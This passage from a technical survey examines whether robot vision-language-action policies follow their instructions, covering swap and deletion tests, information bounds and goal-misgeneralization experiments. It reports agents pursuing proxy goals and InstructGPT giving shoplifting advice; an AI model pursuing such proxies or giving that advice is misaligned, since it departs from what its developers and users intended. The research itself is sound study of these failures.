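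Even perfect pragmatic inference would reveal only what the speaker wants, but an observer of the arm needs to know what the policy learned. The two are more likely to match on unstated preferences if training conveys those preferences in some other way. In imitation training, demonstrators who handle bowls gently convey that preference without stating it. But Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, point out that people may neglect a feature because it is hard to demonstrate, or may never meet a situation in which it matters. Their robot treats features that vary widely between demonstrations as unsettled and asks for new demonstrations that address them. In reward training, an unstated preference influences the policy only if it affects the score, and a learned score can fail to reflect even a stated one. The reward model tested in *CriticHack* (2026) recognised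 the type of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

### Why a hundred successes may settle nothing

Suppose now that everyone agrees on what the instruction means, and the only question is whether the policy uses it. An observer considers two accounts of an arm: it follows the words ($W$), or it does whatever the scene called for in training ($S$). After seeing a result $x$, the observer should update the odds as follows:

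$$\frac{P(W \mid x)}{P(S \mid x)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(x \mid W)}{P(x \mid S)}.$$

The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of arm. In familiar scenes, where each instruction is the usual one for its scene, both kinds succeed 95 per cent of the time. A success therefore multiplies the odds by $0.95/0.95 = 1$, and a hundred successes multiply them by $1^{100} = 1$, so the observer should be exactly as unsure as before. The successes are good evidence that the arm will succeed again in similar scenes, but an observer may easily mistake them for evidence that it understands the instruction.

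In a swap test, the person asks for the plate in a scene that was always paired with the bowl. Suppose an arm that follows words succeeds with probability 0.9, and one that follows the scene succeeds by accident with probability 0.05. One success multiplies the odds of $W$ by 18, which raises its probability from 50 to about 95 per cent. One failure instead multiplies the odds by $0.10/0.95$, or about 0.11, which lowers the probability from 50 to about 10 per cent. A single swap trial gives more evidence about $W$ than any number of successes in familiar scenes.

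These figures depend on what the observer assumed at the start and on the alternative explanation being considered. If only one policy in ten of this type follows words, one success raises the probability that this policy does to 67 per cent, and a second raises it to 97 per cent. An arm that picks between two objects at random would succeed half the time, so a success multiplies the odds that the arm is following words rather than picking at random by only 1.8. If the alternative is an arm that goes to an object's usual place, a success multiplies the odds by about 1.

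A record of success or failure also discards useful information. Suppose a word-following arm fails 10 per cent of swap tests, taking the bowl in 2 per cent of all tests and dropping the plate in 8 per cent. Suppose a scene-following arm takes the bowl in 93 per cent and drops the plate in 2 per cent. If the observer sees the arm take the bowl, the probability of $W$ falls to about 2 per cent. If they see it reach for the plate and drop it, the probability rises to 80 per cent, although both trials count as failures.

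### How much information the instruction can add

The training data may not settle the matter any better than the hundred successes did. Information theory gives a limit on how much the instruction can tell a policy that already sees the scene. Let $v$ be the scene, $\ell$ the instruction, and $a$ the action, taken here as the choice of object. The conditional mutual information between instruction and action is

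$$I(\ell; a \mid v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(\ell \mid a, v)}{p(\ell \mid v)}\right] = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid a, v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

$H(\ell \mid v)$ is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the instruction for someone who sees only the scene. $H(\ell \mid a, v)$ is the uncertainty that remains once they also see which object the arm takes. The difference is how much the action reveals about the instruction beyond what the scene reveals. The inequality holds because uncertainty over a list of possible instructions is never negative.

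If a scene goes equally often with "put the bowl in the drawer" and "put the plate in the drawer", $H(\ell \mid v)$ is 1 bit. An arm that follows the words reaches this limit, since anyone who sees which object it takes can tell what the person asked for. If the bowl instruction accounts for 95 per cent of episodes and the plate instruction for the rest, the limit is

$$-0.95 \log_2 0.95 - 0.05 \log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}.$$

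If every scene has one instruction, it is zero.

Because mutual information is symmetric, $I(\ell; a \mid v)$ equals $H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell)$, the amount by which knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about the demonstrator's action. If training minimises the negative log-probability of those actions, this is also the difference in loss between the best policy that ignores the instruction and the best policy that uses it. The bound therefore limits how much the instruction can reduce the training loss. In a real recording, most of that reduction comes in the early steps, because once the demonstrator's gripper is just above the bowl, the image alone is enough to identify the task.

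### From the bound to behaviour

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) uses this bound to explain why VLAs ignore language. It notes that people usually collect robot data by repeating one task in a fixed scene, which makes $H(\ell \mid v)$ close to zero. The mutual information must then be close to zero too, "theoretically preventing the model from learning any dependency" between instruction and action beyond what the scene already captures.

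The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't support a conclusion about how the policy will respond to a new instruction. If every scene has only one instruction, $I(\ell; a \mid v)$ is zero for every policy, including one that follows instructions perfectly. The scene already determines the instruction, so seeing the arm take the bowl adds no information about it. The value depends on the set of episodes as well as the policy. A swap test pairs a scene with an instruction that never accompanies it in those episodes, so a value of zero doesn't limit what the policy might do in the test.

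The derivation in *LangForce* has the same gap. Lian and colleagues write the best policy as

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) = p(a \mid v) \times \frac{p(\ell \mid a, v)}{p(\ell \mid v)},$$

and argue that when the scene predicts the instruction, the two terms that contain $\ell$ cancel and leave $p(a \mid v)$, a policy that ignores the words. They do cancel for the scene's usual instruction. For an instruction that never occurred in the scene, both terms are zero and the formula is undefined. For one that occurred 5 per cent of the time, the result is the opposite of the one they describe. If demonstrators took the plate only when someone asked for it, then $p(\ell \mid a, v)$ is 1 for the plate instruction and the plate action, and $p(\ell \mid v)$ is 0.05. The ratio of 20 raises the probability of taking the plate from 0.05 to 1. The best policy for these data follows the words completely, even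 though the bound is only 0.29 bits.

As a remedy, Lian and colleagues propose an extra training term that rewards actions for carrying information about the instruction, but no training term can raise that information above the bound of $H(\ell \mid v)$ on the same recordings. They nevertheless report that the method raised success in unfamiliar simulated scenes from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent without new data. Either the instructions in those recordings were not fully predictable, or the improvement came from something the bound doesn't describe.

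When the scene predicts the instruction, the training data don't force a policy to use language, but it may still learn to. A VLA starts from a model that already connects "plate" with plates, and it uses the same parameters in every scene, so what it learns in scenes with several tasks may carry over to scenes with only one. On the other hand, a policy may learn the scene's usual task early, which leaves little error to correct. At 95 per cent predictability, ignoring the words causes errors in only one episode in twenty. Lian and colleagues also trained policies without any instructions and found that they did nearly as well on some benchmarks, so shortcuts of this kind are clearly available. Policies do sometimes take shortcuts, as the agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level did.

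Success is stronger evidence that a policy uses language when the instruction is hard to predict from the scene, as when an experimenter asks for each of four objects on a counter in turn. A policy that ignores the words does best by always carrying out each scene's most common task. If that task accounts for 95 per cent of episodes, a 95 per cent success rate is no evidence that the policy uses language.

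## Training experiments in which agents learned a different goal

Experimenters who control the training scenes can first train an agent only where the intended goal and a proxy, another goal that usually goes with it, call for the same actions. They then test the agent where the two goals call for different actions. If it misses the intended goal, they check that it still acts competently, because a basic failure, such as falling into the first pit, doesn't show which goal it learned. Most agents in these experiments received no language, so only the training reward conveyed the intended goal.

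### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

Langosco and colleagues define the difference by comparing two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the test environment. Either the path comes from an agent that pursues some reward function $R$, or it comes from a "device" $d$, a fixed rule for acting that need not aim at anything. Each explanation covers many possibilities, so they take a weighted average:

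$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities of each reward function and each device. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

They computed both quantities in a small grid world. When a policy went to the place where the goal used to be, the negative log-probability of its path was 14.1 if it was treated as an agent and 30 if it was treated as a device, so the path was millions of times more probable under the agent explanation. For a policy that got stuck after starting from a new square, the figures were 72 for an agent and 69 for a device, which favours the device explanation. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For their video games, Langosco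 and colleagues instead proposed a goal that would explain the behaviour they saw.

Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learning system, not only those trained with rewards. It also requires the model to be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well. Suppose the coin is on a ledge that the agent cannot jump onto, and the agent runs past it to the end of the level. Under the first definition, this is goal misgeneralization, because the run is purposeful and earns no reward. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a failure of capability, unless brief extra training would get the agent onto the ledge. In either case, a prediction that the agent would take the coin is wrong.

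### Coins, gems and shields

In the coin game, a program generates the levels, so the obstacles vary and the agent has to learn general skills. After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent kept running to the end of the level, but it collected the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have by accident. It had therefore not learned to ignore coins completely. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

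The agent may have run to the end because it had learned to move right, or because it had learned to reach the wall at the right-hand end, where the coin used to be. To find out which, the experimenters made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, which supports the first explanation. But the critic, a part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, had therefore learned different proxies from the same training. An observer who had named the agent's goal "reach the wall" would have seen nothing to contradict this until that test.

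Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered. If its designers had described the task as "go to the line", anyone using that description to predict the agent's choice would have been wrong most of the time.

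A learned goal can also lie between the intended one and the proxy. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster hits it. Shields earn no points, but a shield destroys the monster that collides with it. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and then played 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields and took fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It still collected some apples, and an agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly as intended.

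These researchers set up each of those situations to produce a wrong goal, but Shah and colleagues found another case in an agent that nobody had designed for that purpose. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an order that it did not know at first, and in training a partner bot often showed it the right order. When they substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its negative rewards throughout. Its reward function had only ever rewarded it for visiting the right spheres, not for following the bot.

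### How many exceptions training needs

In the coin game, it was enough for two per cent of levels to be exceptions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of how many exceptions an agent needs. In the paper, a training level is "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the proxy can do badly on the true goal in that level. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose the true reward is scaled so that the return from a level lies between 0 and 1.

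A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training stops short of the best policy, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop at the policy that pursues the proxy. If distinguishing levels then make up a share $\beta$ of the levels the policy meets after training, and it loses more than $C$ on each, its average loss is more than $\beta C$. The theorem proves that training can end with the wrong goal, but not that it will, because it doesn't model which of several good policies a network tends to learn.

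The paper's alternative is to minimise regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return, on the levels where that gap is largest. In symbols, training looks for

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G^R(\pi;\Lambda), \qquad G^R(\pi;\Lambda) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda) - V^R(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is a distribution of levels and $V^R$ is the average return under the true reward $R$. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret. Any policy that training brings within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution, including the one it will meet in use. However rare the distinguishing levels were at the outset, a policy that fails on them has high regret, and an adversary that chooses the levels will keep presenting them.

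Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this on simulated mice in small mazes. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and also tried 0 and 100 per cent. The standard method, domain randomization, draws training levels from a fixed mixture. The table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which domain randomization began to produce the intended behaviour.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
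|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10% |

The main results are average returns on 256 test levels, so they show where a method fails but not what fraction of mice chose the proxy. Below the threshold, the mice earned little on the true goal but scored highly on the proxy, which shows that they were still competent.

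The regret-based methods keep a store of levels and train most on those with high estimated regret. Agents trained with each of these methods learned the intended goal in Cheese in the Corner when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The most flexible method also edits stored levels to make similar ones. When it could calculate the best possible return exactly, its agents learned the intended goal in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

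Outside simple mazes, developers usually have to estimate the best possible return. When the estimate was based on the highest return so far, the same method did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. High returns rarely happen by chance there, so the mouse seemed to be doing well already on the levels it could learn most from. When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, regret-based training could help only if the edits created some. The theory also assumes that the reward is correct in those levels, but the designer may never have checked it there.

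### Agents that received their goal in words

Shah and colleagues describe an experiment on a system much closer to an instructed agent. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, to evaluate expressions such as $x + y - 3$ after asking a user for the unknown values. The prompt contained an instruction to give the answer when the values of all variables were known, along with ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns.

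Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate $6 + 2$, it replied "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user supplied the 6. Shah and colleagues describe the goal it learned as asking at least one question before answering. Both that goal and the stated rule fit all ten examples, but someone who had read only the rule would have predicted an immediate answer. Gopher had the necessary abilities, since its questions were coherent and it could do the sum. The experiment dates from 2022, and a current model might well answer immediately. Still, the result shows that an instruction in a prompt doesn't always override a pattern in the accompanying examples.

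*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language-model agent in grid worlds and stated the goal in its prompt. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. The paper conjectures that the model had learned in earlier training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt did not always suppress this association.

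This is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than the coin game. Agents in these worlds collect a key just by entering its square, so some pickups may have been incidental. An agent can also take a useless key on the way to its destination and still do what the prompt asked. The finding is consistent with a policy that mostly follows its instruction but also tends to go after keys, which someone reading the prompt would have no reason to expect.

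### When the reward only approximates the instruction

Agents can also depart from an instruction because their training reward was wrong. Shah and colleagues cannot rule this out in one possible example of goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training contained few harmful questions, so that giving an informative answer earned as much reward as pursuing the intended goal.

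But OpenAI had told the people who compared answers during training to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have preferred answers like this one. In that case, the model learned the behavior that training rewarded. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the preferences on such questions were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the matter open. The user's request was enough to predict the answer, which if anything departed from what the developers wanted.

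Rewards that a computer derives from the text of an instruction can be wrong in a more systematic way. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) examines language reward shaping, which gives an agent extra reward when its behaviour matches an instruction. A trained model compares the behaviour with the text and gives a single score. These scores vary smoothly, so behaviour that only partly matches the instruction also gets some reward. For example, an agent told to "cut down the tree" that cuts something else has matched the action but not the object. The models can also reward the right steps in the wrong order.

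According to Huang and colleagues' analysis, rewarding partial matches slows learning. Each update pushes the policy towards completing the task, and the push is stronger when the gap between the rewards for full and partial matches is larger. If a full match earns 1 and a partial match 0.5, the gap is half what it would be if partial matches earned nothing. Another part of the update pushes the policy off course, and this part grows with the reward for partial matches. In three rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, with instructions taken from players' forums, the researchers found that agents with language rewards learned more slowly than agents without them. They suspect that earlier studies reported benefits because those studies compared the method with weak alternatives.

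Their claim is about speed, not about the goal that the agent eventually learns. The bonus they analyse has the form

$$F_t = \Phi(s_t, a_t) - \gamma^{-1}\,\Phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

where $\Phi$ measures how well the state and action match the instruction, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When the bonuses are added up with discounting, each $\Phi$ cancels against the next, so an agent cannot profit from collecting partial matches along the way. In theory the best policy therefore stays the same.

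A reward that gives outright credit for partial matches has no such protection. Suppose a learned check gives 1 if the bowl ends up in the drawer and 0.5 if any other object does. The arm gets the slippery bowl into the drawer in only 40 per cent of attempts but never fails with the plate. Its average reward is therefore 0.4 if it goes for the bowl and 0.5 if it goes for the plate. Reward training will then favour an arm that responds to "put the bowl in the drawer" by putting away the plate. Someone watching would see the same behaviour from an arm that was trained with a perfect reward but misgeneralised.

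A developer can distinguish a misgeneralised goal from a faulty reward by computing the training reward in the test scene. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that has misgeneralised scores poorly on the reward it was trained on, whereas the arm with the slippery bowl scores as well as it can. More varied scenes can correct a misgeneralised goal, but they won't fix a faulty reward if the same check is used to score them. Minimising regret has the same limit, because its guarantee applies to whatever reward $R$ the developer supplies. An adversary searching for scenes where the arm loses reward would find those where it wastes time on the bowl.

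An approximate reward can still do better than a correct one if training with the correct one never includes cases that distinguish the intended goal from others. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in or near the upper right corner of a maze. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in the maze, recorded the mouse's routes, and had GPT-4 judge which of two routes was better. They trained a reward model on these judgements and used it to guide the last third of the mouse's training, which returned to the original mazes.

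The reward model reproduced only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences, but at least 95 per cent of the preferences it did produce were correct. In seven of ten settings, the mouse nevertheless found randomly placed cheese more often than a mouse trained throughout on the correct reward. When the cheese was always in exactly the same corner during training, the new reward made no difference. Nait El Barj and Sautory appear to have trained only one agent per method in each setting, so chance may explain some of the gains.

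### From one goal to many instructions

Suppose every level of the coin game had come with the instruction "get the coin". The policy could have ignored the instruction because it never changed, so there is no reason to expect a different result. Now suppose half the levels had come with "go to the end of the level" instead. This wouldn't have helped either if the coin was always at the end, because the same run satisfies both instructions. Varied instructions rule out a proxy only if some of them require behaviour that the proxy wouldn't produce in the scenes where they occur.

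When an agent is trained on many instructions, the share $\alpha$ therefore has a separate value for each proxy. Suppose that the instruction names the bowl in 95 per cent of episodes at a kitchen counter and the plate in the other 5 per cent. For the proxy of always doing the counter's usual task, $\alpha$ is 5 per cent. For the proxy of going to the place where the named object used to be, it is zero if the bowls and plates never move. A developer could collect ten times as many instructions for that counter without changing the second figure. The maze experiments suggest that a few per cent may or may not be enough, but results from mice in small grids are not a sound basis for setting a threshold for robots.

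Training on many tasks gives an observer better guesses about which wrong goal an agent might have. If the agent fails at one instruction, an obvious guess is that it is pursuing the goal of another. A robot that misgeneralises in this way may competently do a task that nobody requested, and the observer can describe that error in ordinary words. A preference for moving quickly, which matches no instruction in the set, would be harder to notice.

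None of these experiments estimates how often instructed agents learn the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues say many of their examples tell us little about this because the examples were designed to go wrong. They suggest taking the features that stayed fixed in training and estimating what fraction of them lead to a wrong goal when varied. For a robot arm, these features might include the positions of the objects and the camera, and which instruction goes with which scene. A swap test varies only the pairing of instructions with scenes, but it needs no retraining, so researchers can run it on policies that were not designed to fail.

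## Tests that remove or change the instruction

Researchers have four main ways to find out whether a robot policy uses its instruction. They can train a policy without instructions, delete the instruction when they test a trained policy, swap it for another that is valid in the same scene, or keep it and move the object it names. A high or low success rate means something different in each test.

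| Test | If success stays high | If success falls |
|---|---|---|
| Train without instructions | The scene is enough to identify the task, so ordinary tests there can't show whether a policy uses language | The task requires the instruction, or something that policies learn with its help |
| Delete the instruction | This policy can do the task from the scene alone | The policy needed the words, or the missing text disrupted it |
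| Swap the instruction | The words affect which task the arm does | The arm may have done the old task, or reached for the right object and dropped it |
| Move the named object | The policy can find the object | The arm may have gone to the old place, or flailed |

Most of the results come from LIBERO, whose 40 simulated tasks form four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to see. Ten tasks share a scene in the Goal suite, but each scene in the other three suites has only one task.

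### Training without the instruction

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with its instructions hidden and compared it with one that could read them. Both used the same design, built on a four-billion-parameter vision-language model. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Benchmark | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tabletop tasks) | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
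| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2 | near 0 |

On the first four rows, a policy that never receives instructions does about as well as one that does, so a high score on these benchmarks is almost no evidence that a policy uses language. Lian and colleagues go further and call their finding an "illusion of instruction following", but the policy they trained with language is a different one and may have learned to use instructions even where it didn't need them.

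On the Goal suite, the policy clearly did learn to use the instructions. It succeeded in 97.4 per cent of trials with them and 9.8 per cent without them. All the trials began from the same scene, so only the text indicated which of the ten tasks to do. An arm that always did the same task would match the instruction in one trial in ten, which is almost exactly the success rate without instructions. But this shows only that the policy can tell ten familiar sentences apart, and it may have learned each one as a single label.

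SimplerEnv is a simulator that looks unlike the robot recordings used for training. On those recordings, the policy without instructions had an average error of 0.13 in its predicted actions, compared with 0.08 for the policy with instructions. Lian and colleagues call these errors comparable, although the larger is about 60 per cent higher. Their main evidence that VLAs take shortcuts is that the policy without instructions failed in SimplerEnv. This failure shows that the policy had learned cues that didn't carry over to new scenes, but it had nothing else to learn from. The policy with instructions succeeded in 55.2 per cent of trials in the same simulator, which would be hard to explain if it had relied only on the same cues.

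This kind of comparison is older than VLAs. Some early navigation agents meant to follow written directions through a building did well without using them.

### Deleting the instruction

Deleting the instruction from a trained policy's input tests that policy directly. Fang, Feng and colleagues did this with three VLAs in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026). OpenVLA-OFT is a faster and more accurate version of OpenVLA. Each cell gives the percentage success rate with the instruction, then without it.

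| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 97.9 → 10.0 | 94.5 → 85.0 |
| π0 | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 95.8 → 3.4 | 85.2 → 15.6 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 | 92.4 → 71.6 |

Without its instruction, OpenVLA-OFT does nearly as well as the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without language. It needs the instruction to choose between tasks in the Goal suite but hardly needs it in the other suites. π0 loses most of its success on every suite. This could be because it follows its instructions closely, or because an empty instruction disrupts it, since its training included none.

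Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, also blanked the instruction, but they report a significant drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite. This is hard to reconcile with the 10.0 per cent that Fang and colleagues report for the model on Goal. Fang and colleagues' figure is easier to believe, because an arm without an instruction cannot tell which of ten tasks to do. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a variant that replaces the empty text with the same generic command, such as "do something", for every task. The paper's version of π0, which adds a language-guidance method, scored 79.0 on Spatial, 96.2 on Object, 69.4 on Long and 5.4 on Goal.

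A person who received an empty or meaningless instruction would probably wait or ask a question. When Zhou and colleagues typed "fdsgfdsgsd" instead of a request to put the salad dressing in a basket, the robot arm made nearly the same movement and picked up the salad dressing. *Leap-VLA* (2026) suggests that this happens because VLAs learn only from successful demonstrations, so they never see an instruction that doesn't fit the scene, and they have no action that means "do nothing". An observer therefore can't infer from an arm's movement that it has understood a request.

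### Swapping the instruction

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a swap test on two VLAs and two world-action models, which are robot policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change. Each simulated scene contained six objects that the robot could see and reach. They changed only the name of the object to pick up, and recorded which object the arm went for and whether it completed a task. They also tested the two VLAs on real robots. All figures are percentages of trials.

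| Policy | Went for the named object | Went for the scene's usual object | Completed the named task | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 | 5.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 | 3.3 | 90.8 |

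Every policy did worse than chance, since an arm that picked one of the six objects at random would go for the named one about 17 per cent of the time. The arms usually completed a task, but not the one requested. In simulation, someone predicting which object π0.5 would go for would have been right in 13 per cent of trials using the instruction, and in 86.5 per cent using only the scene's training task.

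However, when Jiang, Cao and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success at the usual task on the Object suite fell from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent, and GR00T's fell from 98.5 to 52.8. Changing the words can therefore affect how well an arm performs without making it follow the new wording.

The same distinction explains π0's large losses in the deletion test. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, that gives familiar scenes new but feasible instructions. On its Object suite, π0 never completed the named task, but it completed the scene's usual task in 45.0 per cent of trials. Its drop from 98.8 to 26.8 per cent without an instruction therefore suggests that it needed some text to perform well on that suite, not that it did what the text said.

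Results on LIBERO-CF vary more than those of Jiang, Cao and colleagues. In the Spatial scenes, π0's gripper touched the named object in 70.9 per cent of trials and the usual object in 37.1 per cent, with some trials counting towards both. Averaged over all the suites, π0.5 completed the named task in 13.2 per cent of trials and the usual task in 60.9 per cent, while the figures for OpenVLA-OFT were 0.4 and 78.6 per cent. When Fang and colleagues removed the usual object from the Spatial scenes, the three policies' average success at the named task doubled from 20 to 40 per cent. Part of the problem was therefore that the policies favoured the usual object, although removing it also left fewer objects to choose from.

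In *Ground, Guide, Act*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of deleting the instruction and changing the object it named. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT lifted the scene's usual object in 90 per cent of 50 trials. With an instruction that named a different object, it lifted the usual one in 94 per cent and never lifted the named one. In these scenes, naming a different object had about the same effect on this policy as giving no instruction.

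Tests that only reword an instruction miss this failure, because a policy that ignores its instruction is bound to be robust to rewording. When Fei and colleagues had a language model rewrite the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent, which could suggest that it understood them. But when they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate dropped to nearly zero. Rewording hurts some policies more, and the original OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5 to 26.8 per cent.

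### When the words select the wrong routine

Language seems to have more influence on which task the arm does in the Goal suite, where a policy has to use the text in training, than in the Object suite, where the swap tests might suggest it has almost none. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked π0.5 to put a plate on the cabinet, and it put a bowl there, as it had learned to do. In other Goal trials, a new instruction led the arm to carry out yet another task from its training. The policy seemed to use the instruction to look up a familiar routine, and an unfamiliar instruction retrieved the wrong one.

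Chen and colleagues labelled 381 of π0.5's attempts at altered tasks. In 52 per cent the arm repeated the original task, in 15 per cent it did another task from its training, and in a few more it mixed familiar tasks. It did what the change required, or nearly did, in 27 per cent, and moved incoherently in only 4 per cent. Two people independently labelled 117 of the attempts and agreed well on whether the behaviour was familiar. The researchers designed the changes to expose particular errors, so the percentages don't estimate how often a robot would fail in ordinary use.

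An arm that looks up routines passes the ordinary Goal tests with 97 or 98 per cent success, which looks like understanding. Jiang, Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the lookup may need very little of the sentence. When they replaced the object names in the Goal instructions with random nouns, π0.5 still did the original task in 81.5 per cent of trials. It may have recognised the tasks from the remaining words, although a person reading the altered instructions would have expected the arm to do something else or nothing.

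Scores for changed tasks on LIBERO-PRO require some caution. Chen and colleagues applied an "instruction-delivery correction" before using the benchmark, which suggests that the original software doesn't always give the policy the intended text. Scores from groups that didn't make this correction may be too low. The changed tasks can also involve new sets of objects, so they are not all pure swap tests. But even with the correction, π0.5 and GR00T scored at least 42 points lower on changed tasks than on ordinary ones, and the swap tests of Fang and of Jiang, Cao and their colleagues are consistent with this result.

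### Moving the named object

Zhou and colleagues gradually moved the target object away from its usual position to see whether policies would still go there. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units away, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4.

Zhou and colleagues' recordings suggest that the arm's errors were systematic. Even after small shifts, it moved towards the place where the object used to be. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle had stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, it grasped the soup. These are individual examples, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how often each error occurred.

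Chen and colleagues tested a more capable policy, π0.5, by swapping the positions of two objects and then shifting them by 10 centimetres. In all nine of these trials, π0.5 adjusted its movement to the shift, so it wasn't simply replaying coordinates, but it reached for whichever object had taken the named object's old place. It used the camera to guide its hand and the remembered layout to decide what to pick up. To someone watching, the visual correction would look like evidence that the policy had identified the named object.

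Zheng and colleagues tested whether the arm could still grasp the right object. Over 8,000 trials on LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 succeeded in 92.0 per cent with reworded instructions and 80.2 per cent with objects that looked different, but only 22.2 per cent when objects changed places and 25.1 per cent when the task changed. In a smaller set of trials, they used a separate controller to move the open gripper above the correct object, then returned control to π0.5. This raised the share of trials in which it lifted that object from 42.3 to 93.1 per cent when objects had moved, and from 40.0 to 91.5 per cent when the task had changed. Most of the failures therefore happened before the grasp. But the controller both chooses the object and finds the way to it, so the experiment doesn't show how many failures began with a wrong choice.

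### What counterfactual training repairs

The obvious remedy is to train on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, but ordinary robot data contain few of them. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit that found fewer than 2 per cent of the instructions in VLA training data were linguistically unique. More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues trained on 25 to 100 per cent of the original LIBERO recordings, success with swapped positions or changed tasks always stayed at least 34 points below success under ordinary conditions.

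*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) creates such cases from existing recordings. A demonstration of putting the bowl in the drawer becomes an example of a mistake when it is paired with the instruction "put the plate in the drawer". One network learns to tell these mismatched pairs from real ones, and another learns to tell the demonstrator's actions from the policy's. Their combined scores serve as a reward for further training of π0.5 on the recordings, without new trials on a robot. The information bound for the original recordings doesn't apply to the mismatched pairs, because they put instructions into scenes where those instructions never occurred.

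Kondoh and colleagues also trained a version with this kind of reward but no mismatched pairs, which lets us separate the two effects. These are success rates on LIBERO-PRO, averaged over its four suites.

| Training of π0.5 | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27% | 25% |
| Reward training without mismatched pairs | 38% | 31% |
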